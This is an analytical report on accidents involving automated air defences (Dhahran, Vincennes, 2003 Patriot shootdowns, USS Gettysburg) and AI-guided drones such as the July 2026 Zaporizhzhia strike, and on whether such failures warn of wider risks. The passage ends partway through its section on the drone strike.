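# Failures of AI-guided weapons and automatic control systems as early warnings of wider risk

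## What counts as an autonomous system, a failure and an early warning?

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone heading for a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia hit a wall and exploded, killing three people. Ukrainian officers and investigators concluded that the drone had no human pilot and that onboard software picked the exact object to strike (Kramer, 2026, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*). Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, called it "a risk for the whole world". The strike could be evidence of that wider risk, but it could also be evidence about one experimental drone, or about the army that sent it to a gas station.

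Automated air defences have shot down friendly aircraft, and automatic controls with no AI in them have contributed to regional blackouts and flight groundings. Some people read these failures as early signs of a larger safety problem, especially in power, water and transport, where AI is gaining control. But this argument depends on vague terms. "Autonomous" covers very different machines, and an "early warning" can be a warning of several different things.

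### Automatic, automated and autonomous

An automatic control system is equipment that measures a process and adjusts it without a person deciding each step. A voltage regulator is one of the simplest. It measures the output voltage of a power station's generator, compares it with a set value, and raises or lowers the current in the generator's electromagnets until the two match. Boulanin (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reserves the unqualified word "automatic" for machines that respond mechanically to sensor readings, follow a fixed procedure and cannot handle uncertainty in their surroundings.

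The Patriot, an American surface-to-air missile system, is better described as automated when it runs in automatic mode. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, and its software sorts them by rules about features such as speed, height and flight path. In automatic mode, it can fire on whatever the rules class as a threat unless the crew steps in. These rules handle far more variety than a regulator's do, but engineers wrote them, and somebody who knew every rule and every input could in principle work out what the system would do. The US Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, treats this kind of predictability as the mark of an automated system, according to Boulanin.

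The Board defines an autonomous system as one that puts together and chooses among different courses of action to reach a goal, using information about the world and itself. The usual example is a drone that selects its own target. Operators give it a place or a type of object, and its software searches the camera image and selects what to fly into.

Of these three machines, only the drone uses machine learning, in which software derives its rules from patterns in many examples. An engineer can read the rules in a Patriot's code. In a trained network, as Boulanin explains, the inputs and outputs are visible but the path between them is very hard to follow. Nobody can therefore be confident how the network will respond to a scene unlike those in its training.

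Autonomy and machine learning don't always occur together in a weapon. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and attack enemy radar emitters from the early 1990s, and it needed no trained network to home in on a radar beam. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 analysis in Just Security, still counts it as arguably autonomous. Other drones use machine learning for a narrower task. Last-mile autonomy is software, often trained, that steers a drone through the final seconds to a target that a person has already chosen. Both Russia and Ukraine used AI like this before the newer drones appeared. An explainer from the Turkish outlet Anews notes that not all military drones are autonomous and not all autonomous weapons rely on AI.

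Experts disagree about where "automated" ends and "autonomous" begins. Boulanin grades systems on separate scales rather than trying to settle the question. He looks at how far humans take part, how sophisticated the decision-making is (from if–then reactions, through planning with a model of the world, to learning from experience), and which functions the machine carries out alone. For example, a Patriot in automatic mode needs very little from its crew, but its decision-making is fairly simple.

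Governments mostly define autonomous weapons by the human's role. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive that governs these weapons, defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". By that test, the Patriot missile system in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, even though it doesn't learn. This report uses the same definition for weapons because it is more useful than one based on how the software works. Investigators can usually establish whether anyone approved a shot, but often can't establish how the code reached the decision to fire.

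Even this leaves hard cases, such as the Zaporizhzhia drone. Its operators chose the gas station, and its software then most likely picked out a propane tank there. The department counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, and a general class of object does not qualify as a "specific group". Propane tanks in general are a class, but the tanks at one gas station seem more like a group, and a lawyer could argue either side. The United Nations expert group on these weapons was firmer in its draft text, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), under which a weapon does not stop being autonomous just because an operator sets the parameters of the target. According to Arab 48's *128 دولة تتوافق على خطوة لتنظيم الأسلحة ذاتية التشغيل* (2026), 128 states agreed on a non-binding document in September 2026, and the campaign group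 Stop Killer Robots complained that negotiators had softened the document's definition in the final hours. The American wording may also change, since the White House has ordered a review of the directive.

### Supervision, and the systems that need it

Human supervision comes in two forms. A person "in the loop" approves each action, while a person "on the loop" watches the machine act on its own and can stop it. Just Security roughly matches the first term to the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons and the second to its operator-supervised autonomous weapons.

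How a system is labelled depends on policy as well as engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone, which can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, as having an operator on the loop. Its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must still make the final call on each target, which puts that person in the loop. An army could drop that requirement by order, without modifying the drone. American doctrine already leans toward such a change. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report, describes revised targeting principles that envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

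How much control a person on the loop has depends on how much time they have to intervene. The Department of Defense requires that operators of a supervised weapon be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A missile crew with a few seconds to press a stop button has much less control than an engineer who has all night to shut down a faulty pump. Yet the department waives its senior review for supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks, when the crew has the least time. If the investigators are right, the Zaporizhzhia drones had no human supervisor at all after launch. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) sets out their reasoning and lists the lack of any antenna for communicating with an operator as part of the evidence.

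The same terms apply to civilian systems. Critical infrastructure means the systems a society depends on daily, such as power, water, transport and communications. Operational technology means the computers and networks that run the physical equipment in those systems, such as pumps, breakers and valves. A voltage regulator is operational technology, and a fault in it can damage a generator or disturb the grid around it. The office computer that prints electricity bills is not operational technology, and a fault in it produces wrong bills. Control-room staff are mostly on the loop, because much of this equipment acts faster than a person could approve each step.

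### Four kinds of failure

The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, to include any inability of a system to perform "as intended or designed", and gives a long, unsorted list of causes. Most fall into four kinds, and a voltage regulator can illustrate each.

Some failures happen because equipment breaks. For example, if a fuse blows in a voltage regulator's measuring circuit, the regulator reads a voltage near zero and drives the generator far too hard. Malfunctions and degraded communications, both on the department's list, belong in this category.

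Sometimes a regulator works exactly as built, but its design is wrong. For example, engineers might make it react so sharply that it amplifies small swings in the grid instead of calming them. No part is broken, and a new unit from the same factory will do the same thing. Software coding errors are failures of this kind.

A well-designed system can also encounter conditions its builders did not plan for. For example, a regulator tuned for a grid of heavy spinning generators may end up on one that runs largely on solar panels. In machine learning, a difference between the conditions a system trained on and those it encounters in use is usually called distribution shift. Boulanin warns that trained systems may fail spectacularly even when the difference is slight. In war, the enemy creates such conditions on purpose, with jamming, decoys and spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals).

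People also misuse or misread machines. For example, a technician might leave the regulator in manual mode after maintenance while the control room assumes it is adjusting itself. This category also includes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it.

These categories overlap. A cyberattack can break a machine, exploit its design or fool its crew. Whether an accident came from bad design or unplanned conditions often depends on what you think the engineers should have foreseen, and a confusing screen is a design error that looks like a human one. Sorting failures by cause is still useful because it shows who else should worry. A blown fuse mainly concerns the owner of that unit, while a design error concerns everyone who owns a copy. Unplanned conditions concern anyone about to face them. A misreading concerns any crew with similar screens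 and training, even if their machine is quite different.

All of this measures failure against what somebody intended. The department has a separate term, unintended engagement, for force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. The Zaporizhzhia drone failed by its operators' standard when it hit a wall. Its course towards a gas station was not a failure in this sense, however a court might judge it, and the drone might have killed more people if it had worked perfectly.

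### Weak signals, near misses and precursors

Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, traces the phrase "weak signal" to 1975 work by the business strategy scholar Igor Ansoff, and summarises the idea as an early, incomplete and ambiguous indication of future change or strategic surprise. An organisation that waits for the indication to become complete has less time to act on it, but if it acts on every oddity it will waste most of its effort.

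According to Yuan's summary, later foresight research examined what happens between a signal and the response to it. Hiltunen argued in 2008 that a signal needs interpretation and context before anyone can use it. In 2006, Ilmola and Kuusi studied the filters that can stop organisations from noticing or acting on a signal that conflicts with their assumptions, routines or ways of making decisions. In an air-defence unit, for example, staff who assume that the radar is reliable could blame the operator for a false track. A wrong classification could go unrecorded because the fault form has no box for it. A sergeant who notices a pattern may have no way to reach the people who could take the battery out of service.

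Almost any odd event qualifies as a weak signal, and people recognise weak signals most easily after the disaster has happened. "Near miss" and "precursor" are stricter terms. A near miss is an event that could easily have done serious harm but didn't, because of luck or a late intervention, as when a crew cancels a launch against a friendly aircraft with seconds to spare. A precursor is an event that contains some of the steps of a worse accident but stops short of it. Calling an event a precursor therefore requires naming the worse accident and identifying the steps that have already occurred. A precursor can itself do harm. For example, a blackout in one city may be a precursor of a national one.

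The Zaporizhzhia strike killed three people, so it was not a near miss. The OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) classes it as an incident, the term for harm that has happened, rather than a hazard, the term for potential harm. The strike could still be a precursor, depending on which later event is being considered. An attack by a hundred such drones on a city's fuel depots would share most of the steps, but a failure in a waterworks' control software would share hardly any, unless someone could show a common flaw.

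### Three claims inside one warning

People who call an accident an early warning may be making any of three claims, and they seldom say which. An accident can support one claim without supporting the others. For example, a blown fuse on a single regulator supports none of them once someone has replaced it and checked the rest.

A failure can be an early warning that the same system will fail again and do more harm. For that to happen, the cause has to remain, the system has to stay in use, and something has to increase the harm. Continued use is the easiest condition to show in Zaporizhzhia, where Ukraine says Russia has been testing autonomous drones since May. The claim that the harm will grow needs a separate argument, such as that warheads will get heavier or attacks larger. Failures also prompt repairs, which tend to make further failures less likely or less harmful.

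Another claim is that other systems have the same flaw. If they do, several may fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. How far the damage then spreads depends on tight coupling, a design in which one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can intervene. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the Russian drones, and Nvidia told Kramer that it sells the same model to students, developers and startups, but this points to a shared flaw only if the computer was the part that failed. The drone's training is a better candidate. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, describes the drone as a tool "trained in virtual reality". If it hit the wall because simulated streets differ from real ones, other software trained the same way could have the same weakness, in a weapon or anywhere else. Ukraine is testing target-selecting systems of its own in Crimea, and Meduza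 notes that no deaths from those attacks have been reported so far. That is only slight evidence against a general flaw, since nobody has published how many flights there were or how they went.

The last claim is that institutions that let this happen will let worse happen. The evidence for it is less about the machine than about who tested and approved it, who had seen trouble before, and what they did about it. Armies and companies tend to keep such information private. This claim also applies the most widely, since it could connect a missile battery to a water utility that shares none of its code, if the operators of both had bought equipment that their staff could not realistically supervise. The Zaporizhzhia strike fits the claim badly. Local air-defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its test drones at civilian objects such as pumps and propane tanks. If they are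 right, no safeguard lapsed and the army was doing what it meant to do, so the strike is poor evidence about a grid operator that is trying to keep the power on.

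## Why have automated air defences missed missiles and shot down friendly aircraft?

Air-defence accidents are better documented than the Zaporizhzhia strike because armies and navies investigated several of them and published their findings. None of the weapons involved is known to have used machine learning, and trained crews sat at the consoles. The accidents therefore show how well people catch an automated weapon's mistakes when that is their job.

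### The slow clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, late in the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 soldiers and wounded 97 other people, and no Patriot crew fired at it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. A Patriot battery was guarding the nearby air base, and none of its parts had broken. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to how the battery's computer kept time.

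A Patriot radar first searches a wide stretch of sky. When it detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next, and draws a small window around that spot. The system then processes only what appears inside the window. If the object appears there, the computer confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the window is in the wrong place, the system filters the missile out.

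The prediction needs an accurate time. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched the system on, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to convert it to seconds. In binary, one tenth runs on forever as 0.000110011001100…, much as one third does in decimals. The computer could hold only 24 bits, so it cut off the rest. GAO's figures imply that the clock lost about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second it counted.

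Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, an error of 0.000000095 seconds per tenth adds up to about a third of a second. A Scud travels hundreds of metres in that time.

| Hours since switched on | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances are approximate and imply a missile flying at about 2,000 metres a second, roughly a fifth faster than the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives for a Scud elsewhere in the report. The 20-hour limit comes from separate figures. Israeli crews had measured a 20 percent shift in the window after 8 hours, and officials at the Army's Patriot Project Office said the system would lose a Scud once the shift reached 50 percent. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so it reaches 50 percent after about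 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its window had shifted about five times as far as the limit, and the crew had no tracked Scud to fire at.

The Army had known about the fault for two weeks before the Scud attack. American commanders had refused to attach data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use recorders, and their data reached the Project Office on 11 February. Officials assumed that nobody else ran a Patriot for 8 hours at a stretch, because it was designed to shoot at Soviet aircraft in Europe and to stay only a few hours in one place. They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could shift the window, but did not specify the number of hours. The corrected software reached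 Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The crew could have managed without a software fix by restarting the computer, which takes 60 to 90 seconds and resets the clock to zero. The Project Office could have worked out the 20-hour limit as soon as it had the Israeli data, but GAO found that officials never used the data to do so.

### A correct radar track on the USS Vincennes

The computer at Dhahran gave the crew no sign that it was wrong. Three years earlier, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an airliner even though its computer was right. The ship was in Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz, investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its Aegis combat system automated jobs such as classifying targets and matching weapons to them. When Iran Air flight 655 appeared on the radar, operators mistook it for an Iranian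 F-14 fighter. Four minutes passed between its appearance and the decision to fire. The ship launched two missiles and killed all 290 people on the airliner.

The Navy's inquiry found that Aegis had supplied accurate data throughout, as Jeffrey Ding recounts in *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents. Aegis correctly showed the airliner climbing, as a passenger plane would after take-off, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might.

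There is no agreed explanation for why the Vincennes crew thought the airliner was descending. Kristen Ann Dotterway, a naval captain who reconstructed the events, pointed to the numbers that Aegis uses to label aircraft. The Vincennes had labelled the airliner 4474, while a nearby American ship, the Sides, had labelled it 4131. Aegis may have switched the airliner to 4131 automatically, after which 4474 passed to a US Navy plane that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. If so, when the crew asked for an update on 4474, they would have received correct figures for a plane that really was descending. Alternatively, operators may have misread the airliner's shrinking distance as its altitude. The official investigations favoured a psychological explanation, "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack unconsciously distort the evidence to fit one. Later examinations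 put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

The first two explanations depend on what the screens showed. Aegis did not display whether an aircraft was gaining or losing height. Operators in combat had to compare readings taken at different moments and do the subtraction in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s for its main contractor, RCA, told Ding that he had argued for such an indicator until he was screaming at his boss. He lost the argument, and this account of it is his own recollection. But the ship did lack the indicator, which would have made either mistake easier to catch.

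### The Patriots of 2003

By the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Patriot had better software and new automatic modes. Three of its 12 engagements in that war involved friendly aircraft.

On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A second check, identification friend or foe (IFF), should have caught the error. In IFF, a battery sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder answers it automatically. According to New Lines Magazine's *A ‘Friendly Fire’ Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026), the Tornado's transponder failed to identify it as friendly, and the battery lacked equipment that might have prevented the shootdown. The British inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they trusted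 the software's classification and fired.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery and destroyed it. Nobody was hurt. About a week after that, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed the pilot. That case had a different technical cause. When several Patriot radars stood close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could combine into a false track that looked like an incoming ballistic missile. Operators called these "ghost tracks".

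A Defense Science Board task force reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It concluded that the IFF equipment had performed poorly and that exercises before the war had already exposed the problem, and was "puzzled" that nobody had pushed through a robust fix. Ding, citing Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons, adds that testers had also found that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army neither corrected this nor covered it in training. Patriot radars also locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots were afraid to fly in airspace the system covered.

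The British crew's deaths therefore had precursors in the strict sense. False classifications, failed identifications and radar locks on friendly jets had all happened before the war, but none had led to a launch.

### The South African gun

People discussing killer robots often cite an accident in South Africa in October 2007. During an exercise at the Lohatlha training ground, a computer-controlled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun fired out of control into the soldiers around it, killing nine and wounding 14. Early press reports suggested a software fault, but the defence ministry's inquiry later blamed a mechanical failure. By that account, the computer didn't mistake anyone for a target. The accident is a reason to worry about that model of gun and how armies maintain it, but it provides little evidence about automated decisions.

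### The Gettysburg and the jets over Kuwait

Aegis was involved in another friendly shootdown on 22 December 2024, in the Red Sea. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing drones and cruise missiles at an American carrier group. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F that was returning to its carrier, having mistaken it for a Houthi cruise missile. Both crew members ejected and survived. A second missile from the cruiser passed one or two plane lengths behind another F/A-18, whose crew had been about to eject.

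The Navy's investigation, described in The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found many problems with equipment and crew. The ship's IFF had been failing on and off, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. A data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft kept dropping out. The crew had reduced the ship's main radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had problems too. Crew members ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The Gettysburg had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier group it was protecting. The investigators still judged the captain's decision wrong on the information available to him. The Navy then discovered that the IFF software problem affected other ships, and it has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

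Much less is known about the largest recent case. On the morning of 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran, three American F-15E jets went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) and said the cause was under investigation.

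Three people familiar with the initial reports told the Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter had shot down all three jets. The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* could not confirm this but thought it fitted the damage to one of the aircraft. A former pilot quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reasoned that all six people had survived because the missiles came from behind and carried small warheads, as heat-seeking missiles fired by a fighter often do. Many people had taken "air defenses" to mean a Patriot. Three days after the incident, when the Journal's report was already out, New Lines Magazine reported that the general consensus pointed to one. Its headline presented the incident as a warning about AI, although the article conceded that software, human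 error or both might have been responsible.

The usual explanation is now that the fighter shot down the jets. Air Force Times' *Congressional report tallies 42 US aircraft lost or damaged* (2026) stated this as fact in May. In *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, Valduga (2026) says that experts who studied images of the incident concluded that an F/A-18's missile hit at least one of the jets, but that public information had not fully explained the misidentification. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated on 5 October, lists the three jets as lost to friendly fire but gives no further explanation. No inquiry appears to have published its findings.

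No one has established that automation played a part in the Kuwait shootdown. If the F/A-18 account is correct, a pilot fired the missiles. An electronic failure may still have misled him, since both types of aircraft carry IFF. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) called his failure to identify the F-15Es the most important missing piece. It is not clear whether the American jets had their IFF switched on. Until an inquiry reports, the case can't support an argument about AI or automated missile batteries.

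### Why the crews did not stop it

The obvious explanation is that the crews had too little time. A minute is not long to question a classification, look for other evidence and overrule a computer, when waiting may let a real missile hit their own radar. The crew of the Vincennes had four minutes, and spent much of that trying to work out which way the airliner was flying.

But a lack of time cannot be the whole explanation, because the crew at Dhahran had four days to notice the fault. For most of that period their battery could not have tracked a Scud, and they had no way to see this. Extra time helps only if something on the screen or in the crew's training gives them a reason to doubt the machine.

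In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, yet leave people to watch the machine and do whatever the designers could not automate. People are bad at watching for rare events, and they lose skills they no longer practise. They therefore have to take control in the most unusual situations, with little recent practice. Bainbridge also saw that if a computer decides faster than a person can, or weighs more information, the person cannot follow the decision and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable.

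A Patriot crew in 2003 saw the software's classification of a radar contact as a label on a screen. To reject the label, the crew would have had to redo the classification or find independent evidence, which came mainly from an identification friend or foe (IFF) system that did not work well.

Operators may rely on an automated aid even when they have good evidence that it is wrong, a tendency called automation bias. The psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in a 1999 experiment, *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*. They gave students a simulated flying task that included watching gauges, which were always right. Some students also had a computer aid that monitored the gauges and recommended actions, and was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students who had it responded correctly about 59 percent of the time, compared with 97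 percent for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it about 65 percent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

Students in a laboratory have less at stake and much less training than a missile crew, so the percentages do not apply to real crews. The comparison between the two groups is more informative, because both had the same accurate gauges and the group with extra help did worse whenever the help failed.

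In a more recent experiment with a task closer to air defence, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human or an AI (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2024). People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-trust it, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. If soldiers behave similarly, a short course on a new system could make them trust it more without making them better at spotting its errors.

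Automation bias explains the 2003 Tornado shootdown fairly well, but not the 1988 Vincennes shootdown, in which the crew disbelieved, or at least misread, correct information from their computer. Telling crews to be more sceptical of their equipment would have helped in 2003 but might have made things worse in 1988. Both crews needed some way to judge when to doubt it.

Crews can also lose track of which mode a system is in, and the best-documented example involves a ship's steering. In August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. About an hour earlier, the captain had put the navigation system into backup mode, which let crew at different stations take over the steering. The crew then lost track of which station controlled which propeller. Ding reports that backup mode switched off built-in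 safeguards, and that the captain had become used to it partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions. An air-defence crew runs the same risk whenever a system's behaviour depends on a setting that somebody else may have changed.

Nearly every inquiry found poor training. The Patriot crews of 2003 were inexperienced and relied too much on the system's output. A fellow officer on the Vincennes recalled that the tactical officer was so uneasy with computers that he used his screen to stick notes on. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control over firing. That seems sensible, but it would not have given the crew that shot down the Tornado more than a minute to decide or a working IFF system.

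John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has studied Patriot crews for more than 35 years, came to doubt that training was the main problem. After the 2003 deaths, his laboratory set up a "Patriot Vigilance Project" to examine whether operators were alert and disciplined enough. The project grew into a review of 20 years of the system's development, and the researchers warned against blaming the crews too much. Hawley and his colleague Anna Mares traced the apparent human failings to decisions that engineers, testers, trainers and commanders had made years before. Hawley said that one early Patriot control panel he tested was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already paid for it.

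### Did the trouble start with procurement?

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, develops Hawley's complaint into a general theory. Most scholars explain military accidents in one of two ways. Some follow Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents, which holds that complex, tightly coupled systems will sometimes fail whatever their operators do. Others study "high-reliability organisations", such as the crews of American nuclear submarines, and conclude that experience and a habit of learning from mistakes can prevent most accidents. Ding objects that both approaches begin their analysis too late, after the weapon is in service. According to one study of military aviation mishaps, 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made in the earliest design stage.

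Ding blames the waterfall model of software development, in which the military writes down its requirements, a contractor designs and builds the software, and the people who will use it try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design costs too much. Jaffe remembered that the Navy's review of the Aegis software requirements amounted to one meeting of a few hours. According to Ding, this leads to accidents in three ways: screens and controls confuse people, developers never learn how crews will really use the system, and known faults stay in place because it is too late to remove them.

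The missing altitude indicator on the Vincennes is a good example of the first, the 100-hour run at Dhahran of the second, and the Patriot's IFF of the third. Ding also cites evidence gathered before one of the accidents. Congress's auditors published a critical report on the testing of Aegis three weeks after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, but they had done their interviews between September 1987 and March 1988, so hindsight can't have produced their complaints. They listed many limits on the tests at RCA's site, which was on land and could not fire missiles.

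Ding has a harder time showing that the development process mattered more than the causes proposed by rival theories. Nearly all American military software of the period came out of something like the waterfall model, including systems that never shot down a friendly aircraft. A factor they shared cannot explain why some failed and others didn't. Ding picked his three accidents because other scholars use them as leading examples of those theories. That makes the test demanding, but three accidents, all American, are a small sample. He acknowledges that several causes overlap in each, and that the ghost tracks behind the F/A-18C shootdown look like the unforeseeable interactions Perrow had in mind.

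Ding's one success story is weaker evidence than the accidents. During the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, the US Air Force planned flights with a tool from its own software unit, Kessel Run, which builds programs in short cycles with constant feedback from users. When the tool began to stall under the load, the team fixed it within 12 hours, and the operation flew out more than 120,000 people. This shows that close contact with users speeds up repairs. But a scheduling tool does not have to tell a jet from a missile in one minute, and Ding acknowledges that the evidence comes from a single mission with different stakes.

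Ding takes his argument too far on Dhahran. He says that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the deaths, because the fault came from the distance between the soldiers and the contractor. That distance explains why the fault existed, but not what happened in the two weeks after 11 February. The Project Office had feedback from users in that period and produced a software correction in five days. This was one of six changes to the Patriot's software during the conflict, a pace already much closer to the quick cycles Ding recommends than to waterfall development. Ding says the correction came late because the Army gave it low priority, while officials told GAO that it took time to arrange transport in a war zone. Either way, a message telling crews to restart the computer every few hours would probably have been enough. The Army didn't send one, which is an ordinary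 organisational failure of the kind high-reliability scholars study.

The Gettysburg case partly tests Ding's theory, since it was not among the cases he selected. Its IFF fault was in the software and affected ships across the fleet, as his theory would predict. But the sailors on watch did not know that their own equipment was down, because reports of the failures had not gone up the chain of command properly, and better software development would not have fixed that. The official summary from U.S. Fleet Forces Command mentions only human failings: too little joint training, "forceful backup" on the ship and cohesion in the group. Ding found the same emphasis in the Vincennes inquiry, whose 153 pages refer to the captain more than 70 times and never mention RCA. He suspects that the officers who staff such boards prefer not to implicate senior procurement officials. If so, official reports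 understate how often the trouble began with the design, and a count of the causes they name would overstate the crews' share of the blame.

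## What has gone wrong with AI-guided drones?

Failures of AI-guided drones are much less well documented than the Patriot and Aegis accidents. Most public information about the drone failures comes from armies at war, companies that sell the equipment, and journalists quoting these sources.

### What the drones do now

Most AI-guided drones in Ukraine use last-mile autonomy, in which the operator marks a target on the video feed and the software keeps tracking it even if jamming cuts the link. According to Janes, a defence publication, Ukrainian operators typically mark the target from 500 to 1,000 metres away, the range at which Russia's tactical jammers tend to operate. On longer flights, AI also takes control only as the drone approaches its target, according to Ukraine's defence ministry in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026).

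Drones that choose their own target are rarer. Russia's best-documented model before this summer was the V2U, a small attack drone in combat use since February 2025. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to run recognition software, but no parts for communicating with an operator. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, adds that observers had seen V2Us select targets independently. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises the Ukrainian government, said that V2Us attacked gas stations in Kharkiv in May 2026 (Gwara Media, *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says*, 2026).

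Drones that pick their own targets run different software from those that leave the final choice to a person, but nobody can tell the two kinds apart by looking at them. They can share the same airframe, camera and computer, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*.

Figures on how many AI-guided drones are flying come almost entirely from the Ukrainian side. In September 2026 the defence ministry said that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but not how many there were. It also said that a human still decides on each strike (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*). Ministry totals in UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026) show that verified drone hits of all kinds rose roughly 2.4 times, from about 105,800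 in January to about 255,930 in September. If the ministry counted both in the same way, the share of hits that used AI guidance grew about fourfold, which could mean a rise from 1 percent to 4 percent or from 20 percent to 80 percent.

The American-made Hornet drone probably accounts for many of these strikes. An unnamed defence source said that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI for guidance and targeting (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). Janes' reference guide describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and attack targets autonomously. The defence source did not say how often a person had picked the target first.

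The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, says the $150 targeting module it sells raises hit rates two to five times, but it has a commercial interest in that claim. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at CSIS and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, wrote that AI-guided drones can often do with one or two aircraft what used to take eight or nine (Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*). Her "often" leaves open how the drones perform the rest of the time.

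The Ukrainian ministry's September test is more informative because it had fixed rules. Seven companies each had up to three attempts to fly a drone 2 kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company needed two hits to pass, and six passed. But with only three attempts, a module that hit its target half the time would have had an even chance of passing.

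The rules, as the ministry describes them, also included no test of whether a drone would attack the wrong vehicle, and none of the published figures covers this. A count of successful strikes does not show whether a drone that missed a truck landed in a field or hit an ambulance.

### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

Three days before the strike of 6 July 2026, Beskrestnov warned on Facebook that Russia had begun using an autonomous version of the Molniya in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia. The Molniya is a cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing drone. He told residents that drone detectors would no longer save them, Костенко (2026) reported the same day in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*. Many detectors work by picking up radio traffic between a drone and its pilot, and investigators later concluded that these drones sent none.

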